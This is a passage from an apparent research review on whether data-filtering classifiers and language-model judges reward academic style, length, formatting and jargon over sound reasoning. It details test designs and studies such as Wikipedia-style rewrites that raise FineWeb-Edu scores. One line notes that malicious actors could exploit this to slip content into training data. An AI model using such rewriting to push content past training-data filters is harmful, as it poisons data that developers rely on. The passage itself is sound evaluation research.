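| Sound | Casual | Ten streets got cameras after a terrible year, and their crashes dropped from 90 to 50. Ten streets that had just as bad a year but got no cameras only dropped from 90 to 70. So the cameras probably helped. | 3.0 |
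| Sound | Scholarly | Ten sites received cameras following an exceptionally poor year, and collisions declined from 90 to 50. At ten untreated sites with equally poor prior-year records, collisions declined only from 90 to 70. The cameras were therefore probably beneficial. | 3.6 |
| Flawed | Casual | Ten streets got cameras after a terrible year, and their crashes dropped from 90 to 50. Ten streets that had a normal year and got no cameras only dropped from 50 to 49. So the cameras probably helped. | 2.4 |
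| Flawed | Scholarly | Ten sites received cameras following an exceptionally poor year, and collisions declined from 90 to 50. At ten untreated sites with typical prior-year records, collisions declined only from 50 to 49. The cameras were therefore probably beneficial. | 3.2 |

The reasoning edit replaces the comparison streets with streets that had a normal number of crashes the year before. Those streets can't show how far crashes would fall anyway after an unusually bad year, so the flawed versions don't rule out regression to the mean. They still have as many sentences, figures and signposting phrases as the sound versions, so a scorer can't detect the flaw by counting these features.

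Academic register adds 0.6 points to the sound argument and 0.8 to the flawed one, an average of 0.7. Sound reasoning adds 0.6 points in casual language and 0.4 in academic register, an average of 0.5. Register therefore affects this scorer's ratings more than reasoning does, and the flawed academic text outranks the sound casual one. A filter that keeps pages scoring 3 or more keeps both texts.

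The flawed scholarly version wrongly scores higher than the sound casual one whenever the average style effect is larger than the average reasoning effect. This is because subtracting the average reasoning effect from the average style effect gives the flawed scholarly score minus the sound casual score. In the example, both differences are 0.2 (0.7 − 0.5 and 3.2 − 3.0).

Scoring both sound and flawed texts in each register also shows whether academic register makes flaws harder for the scorer to detect, which testing only sound texts would miss. Here, academic register narrows the gap between the scores of sound and flawed texts from 0.6 points to 0.4. Jargon had a similar effect on Cruz and Lombrozo's participants.

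The same four scores give very different values of *S* and *R* depending on the cutoff:

| Lowest score kept | Texts kept | *S* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | All four | 1 | 0 |
| 3.0 | All except flawed casual | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3.1 | Both scholarly texts | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 | Sound scholarly only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4.0 | None | 1 | 0 |

At a cutoff of 3.1, the filter selects purely by register. At cutoffs of 2.0 and 4.0, it is perfectly invariant because it treats all four texts alike. No cutoff raises *R* above 1 − *S*. Chen and colleagues therefore ask judges for a graded score, apply the cutoffs themselves, and compare judges at the same level of invariance.

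The size of each effect also depends on how heavily the tester edits. If the style edit only swaps "crashes" for "collisions" while the reasoning edit deletes the whole comparison group, almost any scorer would show a small style effect and a large reasoning effect. Testers can put an effect in proportion by also scoring texts of known quality. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) does this with benchmark answers that are either right or wrong. On a five-point scale, judges that did not have the correct answer gave right answers an average of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. When judges had the correct answer, the gap was 3.30 points. A style effect of 0.7 points would be 44% of the smaller gap but only 21% of the larger one.

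### When the rewrite changes the argument

Language models that rewrite an argument often change more than its style. *CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) had several models improve student essays and very short argumentative texts, then compared the versions on 57 measures. On average, the models shortened the essays by 5% to 37%, depending on the collection, and lengthened the very short texts by about 40%, apparently to add detail. They used longer words and merged sentences. The strongest model, a version of Llama 3.1, merged sentences three to eight times per essay on average but added less than one new sentence. It also inserted more phrases that give extra information about a noun.

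Any of these changes can alter the reasoning. Merging "the city put in cameras" with "crashes fell" can turn a sequence of events into a claim about cause. A shorter version may omit how the city chose the streets. Ratings of coherence and persuasiveness also rose, but language models gave those ratings. The arguments may have improved, or the models may have given higher ratings to prose like their own.

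Huber and Niklaus used models that are now old and asked them for improvements, which makes changes to the argument more likely. A current model told to change only the register should alter the argument less. The risk is greater with flawed texts, because a model that has learned to write sensible prose may correct the fallacy or soften the conclusion. The text labelled "flawed scholarly" would then contain a sound argument, and its high score would be mistaken for style bias.

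To catch this, a tester can list the premises, the conclusion and the links between them in each version, and check that the lists match. The model that wrote the text should not check it. Chen and colleagues use three separate model families to make the edits, verify them and judge the results. Human annotators, who must reach an agreement of at least 0.75, decide whether an edit changes the correct verdict, since otherwise the experiment would only compare one model's judgment with another's. Discarding the pairs that fail leaves the texts that are easy to rewrite, so testers should report how many they dropped and from which versions.

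Rewrites can fail for mechanical reasons. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a Turkish and English test collection in which a length setting accidentally cut one model's deliberately false answers down to a few words. The truncated answers produced a large, statistically robust difference of 32 points between the languages. Reading a random sample of the rewrites before scoring them would reveal such an error.

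### When the scorer likes machine-polished prose

Even when a language model preserves the argument in a rewrite, it tends to fix typos and smooth out sentences. If the scorer rewards this polish, comparing a human original with its scholarly rewrite will overstate the effect of academic register. A paraphrase control addresses this by having the same model also rewrite the casual original without changing its register. The tester then compares the scholarly rewrite with this paraphrase, since both have the polish. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of models that judge image editing, uses a similar control. For eight of its twelve possible sources of bias, it compares against an image with a sham edit, which serves as a placebo.

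Reber and colleagues proposed a related method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), which rewrites each text twice. Write Re(*y*, scholarly) for a rewrite of text *y* in academic register. For a casual original, the single-rewrite estimate of the style effect is

score(Re(*y*, scholarly)) − score(*y*),

and the RATE estimate is

score(Re(*y*, scholarly)) − score(Re(Re(*y*, scholarly), casual)).

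The second formula replaces the original with a version that the model has rewritten twice. The model rewrites a casual original as scholarly and then back to casual, or a scholarly original as casual and then back to scholarly. In both cases, the tester subtracts the casual version's score from the scholarly version's score.

Reber and colleagues tested RATE, which compares two rewrites of the same text, by estimating how starting with a vowel affects a film review's score. Starting with a vowel should have no effect, but they added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these, beginning "It wsa great to see", got −7.6 from a reward model. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and fixed the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this single rewrite therefore makes starting with a vowel appear to lower the score by two points. When GPT-4o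 rewrote the review again to begin with "It", the typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6, so the RATE estimate is zero. Over the whole set, the bias in the natural and single-rewrite comparisons grew as the typos became more common, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives unbiased estimates under two main assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the property under test. Typo correction plausibly meets the first condition, but a change of register may not. A model may add hedges when it makes a text scholarly, but drop qualifications or add an everyday example when it makes a text casual, and these changes don't cancel. The second condition fails if, for example, a scorer penalizes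 typos in formal prose but not in a chatty post.

Double rewriting also can't restore a flaw that the first rewrite removed. If the first rewrite supplies the missing comparison group, the second will probably keep it. The two scores are still comparable, but both are for a sound argument that the tester has labelled flawed, so the content check is as necessary here as in the simpler test. A tester who wants to know how real forum posts score also has to score the originals, because the double rewrite removes their typos and slang.

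### When scores vary between runs

A language model can give the same text different grades on different runs. This noise lowers *S*, which can look like style bias, and can raise *R*, which can look like attention to reasoning. If a scorer repeats its grade for an unchanged text only 85% of the time, an *S* of 0.85 after a register rewrite is no evidence that style matters. Scoring the unchanged text a second time gives the right baseline. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) uses this baseline to study the effect of reversing a rubric's scale so that low numbers mean good work. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) checks what judges do with two identical texts.

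Averaging several runs reduces noise but not bias. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preregistered audit, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 2,377 student essays, normally three times each. One or two runs were enough to get scores that a model would give much the same again, but on three of the four sets of English essays, the models were still less accurate than a second trained human rater. If a model adds half a point for formal vocabulary every time, the average of 100 runs will still include that half point. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that collecting more comparisons from a biased judge only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong answer.

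Sunkavalli also found that the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on the same essays, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A constant difference in severity cancels when a tester compares the two scores that one model gives to a pair of texts. It does not cancel in *S* and *R* at a fixed cutoff, because a harsher model has different texts near the cutoff. All five model updates that Sunkavalli examined also shifted the scores, by up to 133 points. If a tester scored the casual texts before such an update and the scholarly texts after it, the shift would look like an effect of style.

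### When scores pile up at the end of the scale

Language-model judges often use only the top of a scale. In *ConVAWG* (2026), a project that generates artificial dialogues about violence against women and girls, four judges gave 171,155 ratings from 1 to 5, of which 57.5% were 5 and 89.3% were at least 4. A page that already has a 5 can't score higher when rewritten in a more scholarly style, and this can create a false pattern.

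Suppose academic register adds 0.6 points regardless of reasoning quality. On a scale without an upper limit, a sound argument might get 4.8 in casual language and 5.4 in academic register, and a flawed one 4.0 and 4.6. If the scale stops at 5, the sound argument in academic register gets 5.0. Register then seems to add only 0.2 points to the sound argument but 0.6 to the flawed one, and the gap between the two arguments shrinks from 0.8 in casual language to 0.4 in academic register. A tester might conclude that academic register hides flaws from this scorer, although the whole pattern comes from the scale's upper limit.

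The limit can also hide a real bias. If both versions of every text get a 5, *S* is 1 however strongly the scorer favors academic style. And if a tester selects pages because they scored 5, random variation can only lower their next scores, so any rewrite will seem to do harm. This is regression to the mean, as with the streets that got cameras, and the remedy is again a comparison group, here the same pages rescored unchanged.

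The simplest precaution is to choose texts that score near the middle of the scale. A tester who already has the scores can check whether the effect persists away from the limit. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports this check for judges that gave lower scores when they saw an earlier score. Scores still fell in 50 of the 60 combinations of model and task that were not at the ceiling, and the average fall was 0.23 points, so the ceiling could not explain the whole effect.

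A Tobit regression can correct for a ceiling on grades by treating a top grade as "5 or more". *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on how people view policy risks, applied this method to survey answers. In one of its studies, the treatment moved an extra 7 to 11 percentage points of participants to the top of the scale, and the Tobit estimates were larger than those from ordinary regression because the ceiling had hidden part of the effect.

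Even in the middle of the grading scale, the step from 2 to 3 may also not represent the same improvement as the step from 3 to 4. Yamauchi (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, points out that differences between ordered categories are not well defined. In the example with four camera texts, stretching the top of the scale so that 3.6 becomes 4.0 changes no ranking, but it widens the gap between the sound and flawed scholarly texts from 0.4 to 0.8. Scholarly style then seems to make the flaw easier to detect. The flawed scholarly text still outranks the sound casual one under any such stretching, so testers can rely on that ranking more than on the exact size of the gaps.

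Repeating the test on another scale shows how much the result depends on the scale. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) has a model grade identical responses on thirteen scales to measure this. Finer scores can also reveal smaller effects of a rewrite. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) proposes weighting each possible grade by the probability that the model assigns to it. A model that puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 3 then gives 3.6 instead of 4, and a rewrite that shifts those probabilities slightly changes the score.

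Instead of grading each version, a tester can show a judge both and ask which one reasons better. The order can bias the judge, though. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw their answer first, so the tester has to run each pair in both orders. The judge must also be free to call a tie, which is the correct answer when only the register differs. The result still may not carry over to a filter, because a filter scores each page alone, while a judge who sees both versions can notice that they make the same argument.

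## Do educational-quality classifiers reward academic style?

Educational-quality classifiers reward the formal style of an encyclopedia. When two researchers used a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, average scores rose on all three classifiers they tried. The evidence about scholarly prose is less direct, and the oldest of it concerns a filter that had no rubric.

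### A filter trained on reference texts

OpenAI chose web pages to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, using a simple classifier trained to distinguish reference texts, such as books and Wikipedia articles, from random web pages. The classifier in effect measured a page's "quality" by its resemblance to the reference texts, so style affected the score by design.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description. They trained it on 240 million words from books, Wikipedia and web pages popular on Reddit as good examples, and 240 million words of random web text as bad examples. The classifier sorted new texts with 92% accuracy using only the words and short phrases they contained, so it could not evaluate their arguments.

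They then ran the filter on articles from US high-school newspapers, mainly to find out whose writing it favoured. Each score is the probability, as a percentage, that a text is high quality by the filter's standard. For 10,000 opinion pieces, they jointly estimated the effects of topic, length and pronouns. Doubling a piece's length was associated with a score about 9 points higher, and using first- or second-person pronouns with a score about 5 points lower. Topic could matter more than either, with pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring about 35 points higher than pieces about food.

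These comparisons are between different texts by different students, so the longer pieces may also have been better. To see whether the filter tracked other kinds of quality, Gururangan and colleagues compared its scores with outside judgments. They found no significant difference between 9,900 articles from news outlets with a reputation for accuracy and 7,700 from unreliable outlets (p = 0.085). This doesn't prove that the two groups are alike, but with this many articles, the shares of reliable and unreliable articles that passed would differ by about 2 percentage points at most, whatever the cutoff.

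The filter's scores also correlated only weakly (0.12) with examiners' grades on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The grades account for about 1.4% of the variation in the scores, and the essay question accounts for far more. One question asked whether advertisements make products seem better than they are, and essays answering it scored about 67 points higher than essays on the baseline question. After controlling for the question, neither a low nor a high grade had a statistically significant effect.

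Neither standard measures reasoning quality, since a reliable outlet can publish bad arguments and an English exam mostly tests English. Still, if the filter detected sound reasoning, its scores should have shown a clearer link with at least one of them.

### The same pages in Wikipedia style

Educational-quality classifiers learn from rubric grades instead of reference texts, which could have removed the preference for formal writing. However, the best-known one "might overfit to academic looking content" when it gives higher scores, according to its documentation page, Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*.

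Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested for a related preference by having Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, rewrite web pages to imitate Wikipedia articles. They drew 100,000 pages at random from FineWeb, the larger dataset that FineWeb-Edu comes from. They told the model to change only style and formatting, keep every fact, even unimportant ones, preserve names, dates and places, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length.

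They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and with two classifiers from the chip company NVIDIA, which learned from other annotator models' grades.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, Wikipedia style | Rise | Pages that newly reach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 | 5% |

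A rise of 0.30 is a little under a quarter of the gap between the average page's score and FineWeb-Edu's cutoff of about 2.5. The last column gives the share of pages that scored 2 or less as written but 3 or more in Wikipedia style, so a filter would discard the original and keep the rewrite. The paper's abstract puts this share at about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but its body gives 6% and reports a share above 7% only for the Mixtral classifier. FineWeb-Edu had the smallest average rise, but Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz judge it the weakest of the three classifiers at a stricter threshold of 4, where it let through about 1% of the rewritten pages.

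Six percent is large relative to the share of pages that normally pass. On the 46,867 test pages in Hugging Face's documentation, the classifier gave only 7.5% a rounded score of 3 or more. If the rate is similar here, then for every ten pages that pass as written, about eight more would pass in Wikipedia style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that malicious actors could use this weakness to get their content into training data. They don't report how many pages would move from passing to failing, so invariance at this threshold is at most about 0.94 and could be lower.

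Some pages' scores changed much more than the average. In one of the paper's examples, a customer's review of a tea with chocolate chips in it scored 0.52. The rewrite, headed "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea", tells the same story about "a user" instead of "I" and scored 2.76, which rounds to 3. Neither version deserves a 3, because neither introduces a concept from a school curriculum, as the rubric's third point requires. A blogger's invitation to write haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79 after the rewrite removed its "lol" and first-person voice and added headings. A description of a classroom activity on binary code barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.15. It was already orderly and mostly impersonal, and its subject was educational.

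To see whether the effect depends on topic, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted pages into 26 domains, took 20,000 from each, and repeated the test with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Rewriting raised the average score in every domain. In books and literature, nearly three-quarters of the rewritten pages outscored the median original.

Models trained on FineWeb-Edu are better at predicting academic papers and, as Penedo and colleagues also found, Wikipedia articles, but the filter's preference for certain topics could explain this. The rewriting test rules out topic as the cause of the rise, because both versions of a page have the same topic.

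### Where the preference enters

GPT-3's filter favored formal writing because of its reference texts. An educational-quality classifier has no reference texts, but style can still affect its scores through the rubric, the annotator model, the small classifier, or the limit on how much of a page the classifier reads.

The rubric accounts for some of the effect, because its criteria include coherence and a consistent style as well as educational content. Developers still use this wording. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a compact language model for Hindi, adapts the FineWeb-Edu rubric so that a page scoring 4 should have "a clear and consistent writing style". An annotator model that follows such a rubric should give a messy educational page a higher score after someone tidies it. But tidying can't justify the rise in the tea review's score.

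The FineWeb-Edu rubric's focus on grade-school material may not keep out advanced text. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, 2025) used the same scale on Romanian web pages and kept those that scored at least 3.5. This removed most preschool and primary-school pages and increased the share of pages at higher levels. Difficulty and academic register often go together on the web, though they are not the same.

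Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz attribute much of the problem to the annotator model. They chose 100 pages from those whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, with the annotator's grades spread evenly over the scale. Three graders from a group of master's students then applied the FineWeb-Edu rubric to each page. Their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a model closely related to FineWeb-Edu's annotator.

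This suggests that the annotator's grades are too high, but not that they are biased towards Wikipedia style. A constant excess would cancel when a tester compares the two versions of a page. The excess would affect the result only if it were larger for the rewrite, and the paper doesn't report the annotator's grades for both versions. Grading a thousand pairs with the annotator would take little compute. If the grades are about 0.3 higher for the rewrites, the classifier has probably learned the preference from them. If they are the same, the preference probably arises in the classifier.

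The way the 100 pages were selected may also have produced part of the 0.77-point gap. On Hugging Face's test pages, Llama 3's grades average about 1.3, while grades spread evenly from 0 to 5 average 2.5. The sample therefore has far more high grades than the web does, and some of them are high by chance. Suppose people and the model give the same average grade across the web, with the same spread, and their grades correlate at 0.6. On the evenly spread sample, people would then average about

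1.3 + 0.6 × (2.5 − 1.3) ≈ 2.0,

which is half a point below the model, even though the model is no more generous overall. This is regression to the mean again. Picking pages with large score shifts adds a further distortion, because those are the pages where the classifier behaves most strangely.

For the Romanian project, Negoiță and colleagues also compared several annotator models' grades with reference scores for 100 documents. One student had graded 50 of them, and the other 50 were translations from FineWeb-Edu that kept their classifier scores. The models' root-mean-square error ranged from 0.96 to 1.61 points. For Llama 3 70B, FineWeb-Edu's annotator, it was 1.42 with an English prompt and 1.61 with a Romanian one. These figures give the size of the errors but not their direction. A classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of grades averages out random errors of this size, but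 not errors that correlate with register.

Training data could plausibly lead annotator models to make such an error. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of automated grading, proposes that language models learn mostly from formal text such as books, news and papers, and see informal language mainly in low-quality posts and reviews. They may then treat informality as a sign of poor work even when a prompt tells them not to. The study offers this hypothesis to explain its results but does not test it directly.

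All three classifiers prefer Wikipedia style, so a quirk of Llama 3 can't be the whole cause. The classifiers all start from the same embedding model. According to NVIDIA's documentation page *classifiers.fineweb_edu*, the Mixtral classifier was trained on the same sample pages as FineWeb-Edu's. So was the Nemotron classifier, whose model card, *NemoCurator FineWeb Nemotron-4 Edu Classifier*, lists Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct as the annotator. Either the three annotator models share the preference, or it comes from something the classifiers have in common, such as the embedding model or the sample pages.

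The embedding model is a reasonable suspect. Because the FineWeb-Edu classifier is a linear regression on that model's output, a page's score is

score(*x*) = *w* · *e*(*x*) + *b*,

where *e*(*x*) is the embedding model's list of numbers for page *x*, *w* is a list of learned weights and *b* is a constant. If *x*′ is the Wikipedia version, the score changes by *w* · (*e*(*x*′) − *e*(*x*)). Because the formula is linear, the average change over many pages equals *w* times the average shift in their numbers. A mean rise of 0.30 therefore implies that rewriting moves pages in a shared direction, and that the weights reward movement in that direction. The regression can't learn to detect a missing comparison group unless the embedding model already represents it, and an embedding model may well represent tone more clearly than logic.

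The classifier also reproduces its annotator's decisions less well than its published F1 score of 82% suggests. In Hugging Face's table of predicted and actual grades, 24% of the pages the classifier would keep had a grade below 3 from Llama 3, and the classifier would discard 38% of the pages that Llama 3 graded 3 or higher. These error rates give an F1 of 68% for kept pages. The published figure is close to the average of that score and the 97% for discarded pages, which are much easier to classify correctly because they are so common. When the numbers for a page don't capture what earned it its grade, the regression can only use features that usually accompany a high grade, and these may include style.

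Finally, the embedding model reads at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, and the classifier's code cuts off the rest. An argument that begins after that point can't affect the score. Wikipedia articles open with a summary, whereas a blog post may begin with an anecdote. Rewriting a long page can therefore move its main facts into the part that the classifier reads, even if the page's information stays the same. Some of the rise in scores may come from this change of order. Comparing long pages with pages that fit within the limit would show how much.

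### From Wikipedia style to academic style

Wikipedia style and academic register are both impersonal, but they differ in difficulty. One point from the camera example could appear in three styles:

- Casual: "After a really bad year, crashes were always going to drop."
- Wikipedia: "Crash totals usually fall after an unusually bad year."
- Academic: "Extreme annual collision frequencies typically exhibit subsequent regression toward the long-run mean (Smith, 2016)."

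Because the FineWeb-Edu rubric favours easy-to-read writing, an annotator that follows it might prefer the Wikipedia version to both of the others. Academic register could then raise scores by less than 0.30, or lower them. Hugging Face's warning about academic-looking content suggests the opposite, but its documentation gives no measurement.

A closer test is feasible, because developers already rewrite web pages in different styles to make training data. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a study of Portuguese web text, uses one prompt for a clean encyclopedic style and another for a more technical and formal style with specialist terms and complex sentences. Comparing the scores of originals with those of the more technical rewrites would test something much nearer to academic register, provided that someone checked that the rewrites kept the original arguments.

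The Portuguese study also describes its encyclopedic rewrites as clearer and better structured than the originals. If the same is true of Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's rewrites, some of the higher scores may be deserved. Experiments that train models on rewritten text provide some support for this. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained one model only on pages with educational scores of 4 or 5, and another on an equal mix of such pages and their Wikipedia-style rewrites. The first averaged 11.82 across 12 benchmarks and the second 13.14, a gap larger than the run-to-run variation they measured in similar experiments.

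That gain may not come from clarity, since a model may benefit from seeing the same facts in two wordings. Formal presentation is also hard to credit, because rewriting the pages as textbook-like passages in the same experiments gave an average of 11.81, no better than the pages alone. Across 90 rewriting experiments described online, Hugging Face found that educational scores did not reliably predict how well models trained on the rewritten text performed.

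When a page is rewritten more freely, the quality of the original may hardly affect the final score. *Recycling the Web* (2025) compared quality scores for 10,000 raw pages with scores for versions rewritten by a language model, and found almost no consistent relationship between them. This fits the idea that a language model can make nearly any page look good to a classifier. However, it is weak evidence about style, because the rewriting was not limited to style and different classifiers scored the originals and the rewrites.

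Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's test is more informative because their instructions are much stricter, but it has no paraphrase control, so some of the rise may come from Qwen's polish. *Content vs. Form* (2026), which rewrites student essays to a higher level of style while keeping their ideas, also uses a neutral prompt that asks only for a rewrite with the same meaning. That prompt would work as the missing control. If neutral rewrites of web pages also gained 0.30 points, the classifiers would be responding to machine polish, and Wikipedia style would add nothing to the score.

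Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also don't report checking whether the rewrites kept the original content, although they acknowledge that some must contain errors. Their binary-code example ends with a new sentence recommending the activity to teachers, despite the instruction to add nothing. That page's score did not rise, but a similar sentence might help a page that is less clearly educational.

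### From educational value to reasoning

The three classifiers in the Wikipedia test score educational value, not reasoning. Reasoning counts only toward the rubric's fifth point, which the FineWeb-Edu classifier almost never awards. It gave a 5 to three of the 46,867 test pages, including one of the 125 to which Llama 3 gave a 5.

An educational-quality classifier's preference for Wikipedia style therefore doesn't prove that a classifier trained on reasoning grades shares it. A reasoning rubric might make the annotator model's grades depend more on the argument and less on the presentation. But the reasoning classifiers for Meta-rater and CuraWeb come from much the same process as educational-quality classifiers, so they may share the preference. Meta-rater did not test its reasoning classifier on rewritten pages. Testing it on sound and flawed arguments in both registers would settle the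 question for that classifier.

No published study seems to have tested an educational-quality classifier by rewriting pages in casual language. Rewriting accepted pages this way would show how many pass only because of their style, and which good pages the filter would lose if they were written casually. The Wikipedia test instead shows how many rejected pages would pass in a different style, and the two numbers could differ greatly. A page on photosynthesis, for example, might keep its high score in any style because of its topic, or it might fall below the cutoff when rewritten casually.

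The closest evidence comes from automated grading. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* tested how writing style affects the grades that two language models give for mathematics, programming and essays. Both models penalized informal language most heavily in all three subjects. Large language models can read an entire answer and follow instructions to ignore its style, so a small classifier without those abilities could plausibly be more biased.

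## Do language-model judges reward length, jargon and citations?

Some language-model judges reward length, jargon and citations, but how much varies widely between models and tests. A language-model judge is a large language model that grades or compares texts directly, instead of supplying grades for a small classifier to learn from. Most experiments show the judge two chatbot answers to the same question and ask which is better. The results may not carry over exactly to web pages that a scorer reads one at a time, but they show which features can affect a large model's judgments and under what conditions.

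### Length

Software that grades writing rewarded length and long words well before large language models existed. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built the BABEL generator, a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of rare words. Commercial essay-scoring software gave BABEL's essays high marks. It relied heavily on features that tend to accompany good student writing and could not detect whether the sentences made sense.

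Language models can usually tell good reasoning from academic style, but early ones gave short answers low ratings. In *Style Over Substance*, first released in 2023, Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji had people and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether newer judges still favor length. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges compared pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with chatbot answers and human votes on which answer is better. The largest correlation across the judges between difference in length and verdict was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, so length seemed to have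 almost no influence.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built pairs of answers that were supposed to differ only in length. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 short answers, averaging 64 words, and expanded versions, averaging 178 words, that were meant to add elaboration but no new facts. A judge that ignores length should call these pairs ties. Soumik's bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one, so 0 means no net preference and 1 means the longer answer always wins. In another 25 pairs, the longer answer really was better, because the shorter one was the same answer cut off at about 40% of its length.

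All five of Soumik's judges are also among the 21, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement.

| Judge | Correlation with length on MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | Bias toward the longer answer in padded pairs (Soumik) | Share of cut-off pairs where the judge chose the complete answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | 100% |
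| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | 100% |

The five judges rank in a different order on the two measures. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to prefer the shorter answer in the padded pairs, yet it has the highest MT-Bench correlation.

Both results can hold because the pairs are different. MT-Bench answers come from different chatbots and often differ in accuracy, completeness and clarity, while Soumik's padded pairs differ in almost nothing but length. If a judge adds 0.2 points for the longer answer, the bonus doesn't change which one wins when one answer deserves a 5 and the other a 3, but the longer answer always wins when both deserve a 4. Similarly, in a filter for web pages, such a bonus affects whether a page passes only if its score is near the cutoff.

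An experiment on models from 2024 fits this explanation. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six judges on 500 pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions, in which one answer was better. Padding an answer without improving it changed between 2% and 12% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Repeating the comparison with the same answers changed at most 3%. The judges were less stable on a second set of pairs, and Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the answers in those pairs were closer in quality.

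The MT-Bench correlations may be misleadingly small, however. Longer answers are often more complete, so even a perfect judge's choices should correlate somewhat with length on natural pairs. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02, yet all 21 values lie between 0.0004 and 0.0103. That is surprisingly close to zero even if length had no effect on the judges.

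The way the analysis handles answer order could produce such numbers. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and Norman and colleagues' definition of the measure doesn't specify how to combine them. Suppose a 300-word answer beats a 100-word answer in both orders. If the analysis fixes the length difference at +200 but records only whether the first or second position won, one verdict counts for length and the other against it, so a consistent preference for long answers cancels out. If the analysis recalculates the length difference for each order, the preference still shows. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, which would let others check. They limit their conclusion to the one comparison prompt they used, and they suppressed the built-in reasoning of models that have it.

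Soumik's scores come from 50 pairs, and the margin of error can be as large as 0.28 in either direction, so only Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred longer answers. The scores for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are compatible with no preference. Soumik's scores also depend on the prompt. GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.28 when Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning and a grade on each of several criteria.

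Padding a text without changing its claims is also difficult. Chen and colleagues asked three annotators to compare scientific sentences with padded versions. In 31 of the first 46 pairs, at least two of the three said that one version claimed more than the other. The language model that wrote the padding had used phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something about the evidence. Filtering out these phrases cut the number to 5 of 46, but the annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changed the claim. One thought it did in 32 of the 46 pairs, while the other two almost never thought so. Chen and colleagues therefore dropped padding from their set of harmless edits. Soumik's padded answers may contain similar additions, and a judge that prefers them could be responding partly to content.

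Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. The judges compared plain-prose answers with the same content in Markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. Soumik showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown, with scores from 0.40 to 0.76, while the fifth, GPT-4o, scored 0.10. The preference was strongest for mathematics, coding and factual questions, and weakest for creative writing.

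To test whether Markdown was simply easier to read, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs without knowing which position held the Markdown version. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, whereas the four judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Two readers are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap is large. The judges' bias toward Markdown could favor a blog post with headings and bullet points over a dense academic paragraph. Soumik did not compare formal with casual language.

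### Jargon

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how models and people respond to jargon. GPT-4o answered 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. It then rewrote each answer with more jargon, and rewrote the result to remove the jargon. This double-rewrite method, from Reber and colleagues, keeps machine polish from favoring one side. In one example, "healthy blood pressure" becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people compared the versions of each answer, and their majority vote counted as the human preference.

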